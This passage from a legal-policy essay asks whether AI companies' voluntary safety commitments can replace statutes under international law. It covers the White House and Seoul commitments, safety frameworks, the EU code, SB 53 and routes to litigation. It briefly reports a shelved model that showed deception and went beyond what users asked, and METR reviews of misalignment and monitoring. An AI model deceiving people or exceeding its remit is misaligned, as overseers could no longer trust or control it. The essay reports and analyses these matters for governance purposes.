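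Delegation can go wrong even under an established public regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators for the US House of Representatives later criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. Economists call it *capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk of capture is an objection to public regulation as well as to private rules, but voters can replace the government that appointed a captured agency, whereas they cannot replace a company's board.

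Consent is the hardest thing for industry rules to supply. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, thinks fears of corporate rule are exaggerated, because private bodies take part in global governance only when states allow it, and states can change their minds. Accountants' associations from ten countries set up her example, the International Accounting Standards Board. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. As its influence grew, so did criticism that it lacked members from outside business, and it became a public-private hybrid with a monitoring board under state control.

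The accounting example supports the view that private rules can gain legitimacy over time if states adopt them openly and then demand a share of control. The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because an accounting standard has little effect until a state or a stock exchange requires companies to use it, whereas a frontier developer's decision about what is safe enough to release takes effect immediately in every country where people can use the model.

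Daugirdas also describes a dispute in which the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 because the company limited how its AI could be used. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Congress makes the rules and Anthropic does not. This fairly states the argument from consent, although Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. The dispute also shows that a government that relies on industry rules may press a company to loosen them.

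People in State C chose neither the developer's board nor State A's parliament, so a statute in State A would no more have their consent than a code would. Daugirdas reports that developing countries have long been wary of giving private bodies more influence in international organisations, partly because they expect to lose influence themselves. State C has some ways to influence another government, through diplomacy, treaties and courts, but far fewer ways to influence a foreign company.

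### How industry practice becomes a legal standard

Industry rules can affect a state's obligations even if they do not satisfy those obligations. Companies cannot create customary international law; the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that only the practice of states, and in some cases international organisations, contributes to it. But companies' conduct can become evidence of what reasonable care involves.

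In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS explained that due diligence changes over time, since measures that were once sufficient may become insufficient in light of new knowledge. For example, the older seabed rules, on nodules, required companies to use the best technology available to them, while later rules on another kind of mineral deposit required "best environmental practices". The Chamber inferred that states had become convinced the higher standard was needed, and held that the older rules should normally be read in light of it.

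The same could happen with frontier AI. If most developers begin to test their models for help with biological weapons before release, State A can no longer say that such tests are impossible or ruinously expensive. If one developer on its territory refuses to run them, State C can ask why State A did not require it to do what its competitors already do. Voluntary practice would strengthen the case for a binding rule. This is an inference from the seabed opinion and from the International Court's willingness to draw standards of diligence from non-binding norms, and no court has yet applied it to AI.

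Domestic negligence law works similarly. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court considered two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have let the crew hear a storm warning. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available precaution. Common practice in an industry is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. A developer in State A that followed its industry's code could still lose in court if the whole industry had been careless, and one that ignored the code would find it hard to explain why.

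This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. If a developer publicly commits to a precise safety test, a claimant may later cite that commitment as proof of what a careful company does, while a competitor that promised only to take safety seriously gives the claimant nothing to cite. A statute requiring every developer to run the same test would remove the advantage of promising less.

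## Do the AI companies' own safety commitments meet those conditions?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Many of these companies have since made commitments to other governments and published their own safety policies. If State A has no statute, it would have to rely on commitments like these to show a court that it took reasonable care.

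### The White House commitments

The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, internally and with outside help. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. Their other four promises were to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

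The companies intended these promises to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The promises also covered only new models more powerful than existing ones. In the September 2023 version, a new model had to be more powerful than the company's own best model, so the promises did not cover a second dangerous model that was no more capable than the company's first.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their eight promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published about them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest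 at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks only because they made no models that produce either.

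A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. But nobody else had the job of checking, because the White House set up no way to monitor the promises. State C, like the researchers, could not tell a developer that guards its weights well from one that does not guard them at all.

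Some of the promises were also too vague to break. The companies promised to protect children, for example, but didn't say how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some of the child abuse there impossible to detect.

The companies that matter most scored higher. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. State A might have a reasonable case if those six were the only companies able to build dangerous models.

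### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The hosts, Britain and South Korea, had negotiated a text more precise about severe risks than the White House promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

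A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, for instance, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model. An outsider can hold the company to such a rule only if the company has defined both the condition and the safeguards in advance.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Several of their findings bear directly on whether the frameworks could replace a statute:

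- Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause can keep that promise and carry on.
- No company scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- Several companies judged risk relative to what their competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.
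- Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.
- For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do in place of safeguards they would apply.

These scores have two limitations. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with a thin framework might still be careful in practice. They also compared a young industry with others that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting commitments their competitors had already made.

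### Promises that companies changed

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Outsiders often cannot tell a sensible correction from a retreat, because the companies do not always publish a list of changes with reasons. OpenAI was unusually open about one such change. Its April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

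Anthropic's policy is the most instructive case because the company had promised the most. In 2023 it published the first framework of this kind, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In a list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the campaigner Nathan Calvin says the third version of the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also argued, more generally, that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

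Amodei reasonably argues that the public may end up less safe if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not. But the same competition makes a voluntary promise to stop unreliable, because a developer has the most to lose by keeping it when competitors are close behind. A law that applied to all developers would remove this reason for breaking the promise.

Companies can also change their thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to the rules on redaction and review. The new thresholds may well be better, but the problem remains that the company sets them, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can revise them.

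American law gives these promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors. Both rules punish a company for describing its conduct falsely, but neither prevents it from openly changing its policy.

### Self-restraint in 2026

The best evidence in favour of industry rules is OpenAI's decision, confirmed in late September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No statute required this costly decision about a product that OpenAI had described as state of the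 art.

OpenAI made two similar decisions that year. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

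These decisions show that a company's internal tests can change what it does, so safety frameworks are more than publicity. They do not show that the next company will do the same. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could lawfully have released the model anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but nobody outside the two companies had the authority to decide which of them was being careful enough.

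Governments can also cause delays. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for some weeks that summer after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns. State A could not count this delay as industry self-restraint.

The same August report also contains evidence on the other side. Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in one part of its operations, across 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded a favourable verdict that it had reached in February. It deserves credit for publishing this, but the public had to rely on the company to discover and admit that a safeguard it considered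 important was missing.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done the most detailed outside reviews of developers' own risk assessments. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

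In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the conclusion was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' still-limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

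That finding is awkward for State A. If the models were safe mostly because they were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, the industry's rules had not yet been tested in the situation they were written for. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. State C, which has only the public version, would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

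Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing sharp criticism to be published, but readers of the next review cannot assume that it will do so again.

Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic then widened the access. In mid-October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Two publications followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible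 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and a public regulator would also keep some trade secrets. But a regulator with the same evidence could act on it, whereas METR can only publish what the company leaves in.

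Outside scrutiny also depends on which companies agree to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, but other developers had no obligation to join.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved its model, President Trump and six AI companies signed a new voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent, that the companies promised to protect systems from unintended access, and that Trump planned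 a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Independent audits would be a real improvement on the promises of 2023, which nobody had to verify. But the accord does not create legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). If an auditor finds and reports a dangerous fault, the company can decide what to do about it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, State C's objections to the accord will be much weaker.

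### A voluntary standard written by governments

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is a voluntary standard written by governments rather than companies. Committees of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, approved it in January 2026. The guidance asks companies to build responsible conduct into their management, look for possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track and report the results, and help put right any damage (OECD, 2026). It covers AI developers, suppliers of data and computing power, investors, and companies that use AI.

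Some of its practical examples, such as securing model weights, watching for insider threats and limiting what risky users can do, are close to what a frontier AI statute would contain. If severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent, companies should stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk.

The OECD's standards do not bind companies. The OECD describes them as voluntary and separates them from questions of legal liability. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the final text did not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment, but still considers the text a useful resource.

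Victims do have somewhere to complain. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about breaches. If State A adheres to them, a patient from State C could complain to its office about the developer. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot make the company take part or pay compensation.

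The guidance may help State C more as a measure of State A's own diligence. Non-binding standards can help define reasonable care, so if State A had endorsed securing model weights at the OECD, it would struggle to argue that this precaution is an unusual demand.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with contributions from developers, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. It requires them to write a safety framework, assess each model before putting it on the EU market, report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, and in most cases let independent outsiders evaluate the model. When a company changes its framework, it must record what it changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that such records were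 missing elsewhere.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. For signatories, the European Commission mainly checks that they follow the code. Meta, which has not signed, must meet the same duties by some other means and can expect more questions about how it does so. A company that withdrew from the code would be in the same position. The AI Act therefore meets the conditions that the Seoul commitments did not. Its duties are binding, apply to every developer that puts such a model on the EU market, and remain in force if a company's leaders change their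 minds.

As the public supervisor, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. By December 2026 there was little evidence of how well it would use these powers, most of which were only four months old.

Victims get less from the arrangement. The AI Act does not let an injured patient claim compensation from a model's developer, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The EU's revised rules on defective products help somewhat by covering software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when a criminal has misused the model. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a dangerous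 model that a company uses only internally.

### California and New York

California, by contrast, turns a company's own promises into legal duties through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. A developer that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover internal use of the model as well as its release. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

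Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, usually within 15 days, and employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars for each violation, which is little for a large company. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be 300 million dollars for a developer with 10 billion dollars in revenue.

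SB 53 thus makes companies' promises binding and prevents companies from dropping them silently, but it does not require the promises to be good. A company must describe its approach to subjects such as testing and security, but it can decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. If it writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause, the attorney general will find it almost impossible to prove a violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

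The prospect of a fine gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague. A possible example is the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic created alongside its main policy. Calvin objects that it is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended this, too, as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious goals, but the separation leaves those goals without legal force.

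The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not require a report.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, giving New York stronger public supervision than California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

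The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement with the governor left this out. That provision would have helped State C most, because it limited what a company could release, not only what it had to disclose.

Neither state lets victims sue a developer for breaching the statute, although they can still bring ordinary negligence claims. Congress could also override both laws.

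### What a licensing law would add

The EU, California and New York all let a company go ahead on its own judgement and hold it accountable afterwards. A licensing law would make the company wait for a public body's approval before it released a frontier model, or perhaps before it trained one. The difference matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

China comes closest to a licensing system. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public an AI service that could influence opinion. This shows that a government can control releases in a fast-moving industry. But officials mainly check for political and other forbidden content, so the system is weak evidence that they would recognise a model that can design a pathogen. It also shows the danger that a government will use a licence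 to control speech.

Licensing does not automatically help victims either, and it may even help a developer's defence, since the company can point out that the government approved the model. Nuclear law deals with this by making the operator of a power station pay for an accident even without proof of fault, and carry insurance. A licensing law for frontier AI would need a similar rule to give patients in State C a reliable remedy.

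Neither a licensing law nor a statutory code can do much about a model that somebody abroad has published for anyone to download.

The table compares the three kinds of regime. The middle column assumes a statute at least as strong as the EU's, because a disclosure law like California's would do worse on the content of the rules and on supervision.

| Condition | Purely voluntary regime | Code backed by statute | Licensing law |
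|---|---|---|---|
| The text permits it | Partly: only where an obligation accepts measures other than law | Mostly: a criminalisation clause still needs an offence | Mostly: a criminalisation clause still needs an offence |
| The rules bind the companies | No, apart from laws against misleading consumers and investors | Yes | Yes, and before release |
| They cover every relevant company | No: companies choose whether to sign | Mostly: every developer on the market, but not models published abroad | Mostly: the same gap for models published abroad |
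| A public body supervises them | No: reviewers depend on the company's invitation | Yes, if the body has enough expertise | Yes, with the same need for expertise |
| Victims have a remedy | No, beyond ordinary negligence law and mediation | Partly: only if the statute or other law provides one | Partly: only if the statute or other law provides one |
| Nobody can drop them at will | No: a company can revise its own policy | Yes: a company can leave the code but not the statute | Yes: only the legislature can repeal the law |

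## Who can hold a state responsible for failing to legislate?

If State A relies on company promises where international law requires a statute, nothing happens until somebody complains. The complainant needs *standing*, the right to bring the claim, and a court or committee with *jurisdiction*, the power to hear it. For a claim about AI, jurisdiction is usually harder to establish, because international courts can generally judge only states that have consented to their jurisdiction.

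### Claims by other states

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the rules on who may bring a claim. Article 42 lets an injured state claim if the other state owed the duty to it individually, or if the breach specially affects it. State C meets this test once its patients have died. Article 48 also lets a state that has suffered no harm claim if the duty protects a collective interest of a group to which it belongs, or is owed to the international community as a whole.

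This wider standing covers some duties to legislate. Belgium sued Senegal simply as another party to the Convention against Torture. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya minority, many of whom had fled to Bangladesh. In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the International Court of Justice held that the victims' nationality was irrelevant to standing and that The Gambia could claim under several articles, including Article V, which requires parties to enact legislation. Under a treaty of this kind, State C could object to a missing statute before anyone had died. Under the no-harm rule, however, a state that faces no particular danger from State A's developers may have no standing.

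The Court ruled against Myanmar on 19 November 2026, seven years after The Gambia filed its case. This was the first time the Court had condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026).

The Court could hear that case only because Article IX of the Genocide Convention gives it jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention. Without such a clause, both states must agree to submit the particular dispute, or both must have filed general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Fewer than eighty states have filed one. Customary law has no disputes clause, so a claim under the no-harm rule would need one of these two forms of consent.

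The treaties that most clearly require legislation on weapons and hacking offer little help in holding a state responsible for failing to legislate. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, complaints go to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. In 2022, Russia complained about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Budapest Convention, a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if both parties agree.

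The countries with the leading developers have mostly kept out of reach:

| Route | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, by general declaration | No (withdrew in 1985) | No | Yes, with exceptions | No (withdrew in 1974) |
| UN Human Rights Committee, complaints by states | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UN Human Rights Committee, complaints by individuals | No | No | No | Yes |
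| European Court of Human Rights | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Even a state that has accepted jurisdiction will often dispute it. In September 2026, Germany asked the Court to dismiss Nicaragua's case over Germany's support for Israel, as AFP reported in *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). State A might also argue that the Court cannot proceed without State B, because the 1954 *Monetary Gold* precedent bars it from deciding a case whose very subject is the responsibility of an absent state. That argument would probably fail, because the Court can decide whether State A should have regulated its developer without deciding whether State B did anything wrong.

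### Complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee

Druzin and colleagues think human rights bodies are a promising route because many of them can already hear complaints, whereas other international tribunals with jurisdiction over threats from AI may be hard to find. They are generally right, but this route helps least against the United States and China.

Individuals can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee only about the more than 110 states that have joined the First Optional Protocol to the Covenant. A complainant must normally try the domestic courts first and must be a victim, not just a critic of the government's policy. In 1995 residents of French Polynesia complained that French nuclear tests in the Pacific endangered their lives. The Committee rejected the complaint in 1996 because they had not shown that the tests posed a real threat to them. Someone who fears what a frontier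 model might do would face the same objection. A patient whose hospital had already been attacked would have a better chance.

A state can complain to the Committee about another state under Article 41 of the Covenant if both have accepted the procedure. The United States accepted it in 1992. If State C had also accepted it, State C could complain that the United States fails to protect US residents from frontier AI, which would avoid the dispute about people abroad. State C would gain little, because the Committee can only try to arrange a friendly settlement and then report the facts. No state had used the procedure by the early 2020s.

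The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can also hear petitions against the United States, under a 1948 declaration that the United States considers non-binding. The Commission has held a hearing on AI and human rights (TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*), but its record on global threats is discouraging. It declined to process a 2005 petition in which Inuit petitioners blamed American emissions for the loss of their way of life.

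### The European Court of Human Rights

Members of the Council of Europe cannot opt out of the European Court's jurisdiction. Applicants must be victims, have used up their domestic remedies, and apply within four months of the final domestic decision.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court set a high threshold for individuals who complain about climate policy. They must show that they are intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection. Associations can bring complaints more easily, since they do not have to prove that any of their members would qualify as a victim. An association must be lawfully established or otherwise entitled to act in the country, must exist to defend people's rights against climate change, and must genuinely represent those at risk.

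An AI safety group could be set up to meet equivalent conditions, but the Court might still refuse to hear it. The Court justified the exception by the special features of climate change, and nine months later, in *Cannavacciuolo*, it refused to extend it to associations complaining about toxic waste. The group would have a better chance if it found a resident whose own hospital or water supply is demonstrably exposed.

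Article 33 of the European Convention lets any member state bring any alleged breach by another member state to the Court, without having to identify a victim. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Court accepted that a state may challenge a law in the abstract if its text is clear enough. Nobody has tested whether a state may challenge the *absence* of a law in the same way. If States A and C were both members, this would still be State C's best court, because State C could base its claim on the danger to State A's residents and would not need State A's consent.

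### Domestic courts

*Urgenda* is the model for enforcing such duties in domestic courts. In 2013 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and 886 citizens sued the Netherlands. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention, which Dutch judges apply directly. Dutch law also lets foundations sue in the general interest, so Urgenda did not have to meet the Strasbourg court's test for victim status.

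The government objected that judges cannot tell parliament to legislate. The Supreme Court accepted that judges may not order a law with particular content, but held that this order required only a result and let the state choose how to achieve it.

A claimant in an AI case would have no number like the 25 per cent emissions cut that the Dutch courts ordered. The judges took that figure from a range for developed countries that had wide support among scientists and governments, but there is no agreed maximum for the risk from a frontier model. The claimant would have to ask for some kind of binding framework instead, which is much closer to asking for a statute.

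How far judges can go depends on the country. Germany's Constitutional Court found the national climate law inadequate in 2021 and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to amend it. In Britain, people can sue public authorities for violating Convention rights, but the Human Rights Act expressly excludes a failure to introduce or pass legislation. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that its courts cannot apply the main provisions directly, so an American claimant would have to rely on the constitution. Twenty-one young people did so in *Juliana v. United States*, but an appeals court held in 2020 that it had no power to order the climate plan they wanted.

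### Asking the International Court for an opinion

State A cannot veto an advisory opinion. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly request one from the International Court of Justice on any legal question, and a request can pass without broad support. The Assembly's 2008 request about Kosovo passed by 77 votes to 6, with 74 abstentions.

The climate request is the obvious template. Law students in the Pacific began campaigning for it in 2019, and Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021. According to powerlaw.africa's *UN* (2023), Vanuatu introduced the resolution with 132 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 29 March 2023. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, lists Britain as a sponsor. The United States and China neither sponsored it nor forced a vote. The Court delivered its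 opinion in July 2025, nearly 28 months after the request and about six years after the students started.

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice to give an advisory opinion quickly. For example, in December 2024 it requested an opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations (*The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion*, 2024), and the Court answered in ten months.

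As of early December 2026, no state or UN body appears to have asked an international court for an opinion on AI. The UN General Assembly came nearest in December 2024, when its resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, but it did not request an opinion. Guatemala's 2024 request to the Inter-American Court is about democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *The Question of Democracy Before the Inter-American Court* (2026) explains.

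A sponsor might ask the Court what states must do, under the no-harm rule and the right to life, to prevent serious harm from AI developers on their territory. This would raise the main uncertainty in State C's case directly. It would also be risky, because the judges might answer that the no-harm rule does not cover software, and State A would then cite the opinion for decades. Other bodies could build on a favourable answer. The Assembly followed up the climate opinion with a resolution in May 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action*. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026) tracks how domestic judges have begun to refer to the recent climate opinions.

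### Can a court order a statute?

A state that has broken an international obligation must stop the breach if it is continuing, guarantee that it will not happen again if circumstances require, and make full reparation for the injury. If the breach is a failure to act, the state must act to stop it. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition* says that the duty to stop, unlike the duty to restore the earlier situation, has no exception for disproportionate burdens. State A could therefore argue that the burden was too great when the court decides what diligence required, but not after the court has found a breach.

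Courts still tend to leave the method to the state. *LaGrand* (2001) concerned German prisoners whom American authorities had not told of their right to consular help. The International Court specified what the United States must do after any future breach but let it choose the means. In 2012 the Court told Italy to ensure that certain judgments against Germany ceased to have effect, by legislation or another method of its choosing. Italy passed a law the next year, but its constitutional court struck down the key provision in 2014.

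The position is different where the obligation specifies a law. If State A had no penal legislation against chemical weapons, a court with jurisdiction could declare that it must enact some, because nothing else would meet the obligation, though State A's parliament would still write the text. Under the no-harm rule or the right to life, a court would probably order effective binding rules and let State A choose the scheme. Human rights bodies are sometimes more specific. The UN commentary notes that they frequently ask states to change or repeal laws, and cites Human Rights Committee decisions against Uruguay from the early 1980s.

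Compensation is harder to obtain than a declaration that a state broke the law. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia, the International Court held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not proved that action by Serbia would have averted it. State C would have the same difficulty if the attacker could have used another model. Under Article 39 of the Commission's articles, a court could also reduce State C's compensation if the hospitals had negligently left their computers unprotected.

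The Court also cannot enforce its judgments. A winning state can go to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto measures there. Myanmar's government dismissed the November ruling as unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)). Velez (*Myanmar* (2026)), writing for the International Commission of Jurists, called for real accountability and reparations to follow the ruling.

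### Countermeasures

State C can also act without a court. It can close its market to State A's models, or go further and take a *countermeasure*, which means temporarily breaking one of its own obligations in order to make State A comply. For example, if State C had promised in a trade agreement not to demand source code, it could suspend that promise and inspect State A's models, unless the agreement's rules prevented this.

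Under the Commission's articles, State C must first call on State A to comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, be as reversible as possible, and end once State A complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The articles leave open whether states that have not suffered injury may also take such measures.

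The greatest danger for State C is being wrong about the law. A countermeasure is lawful only against a state that has committed a breach, so if a tribunal later found that the no-harm rule does not cover software, State C would itself be in breach. Countermeasures are therefore a poor way to enforce such an uncertain duty.

### Could force ever be lawful?

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 blog post by Future of Citizenship, raises the question of using force to stop rogue AI. The UN Charter bans force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Failing to pass a statute is not an armed attack. A cyberattack that killed as many people as a bombing might be one, but the state that failed to legislate would not have launched it, and states disagree about when a country may strike at private attackers on another's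 territory. Self-defence against a model that has not yet attacked anyone would be even harder to justify, because even states that accept anticipatory self-defence generally require an imminent attack.

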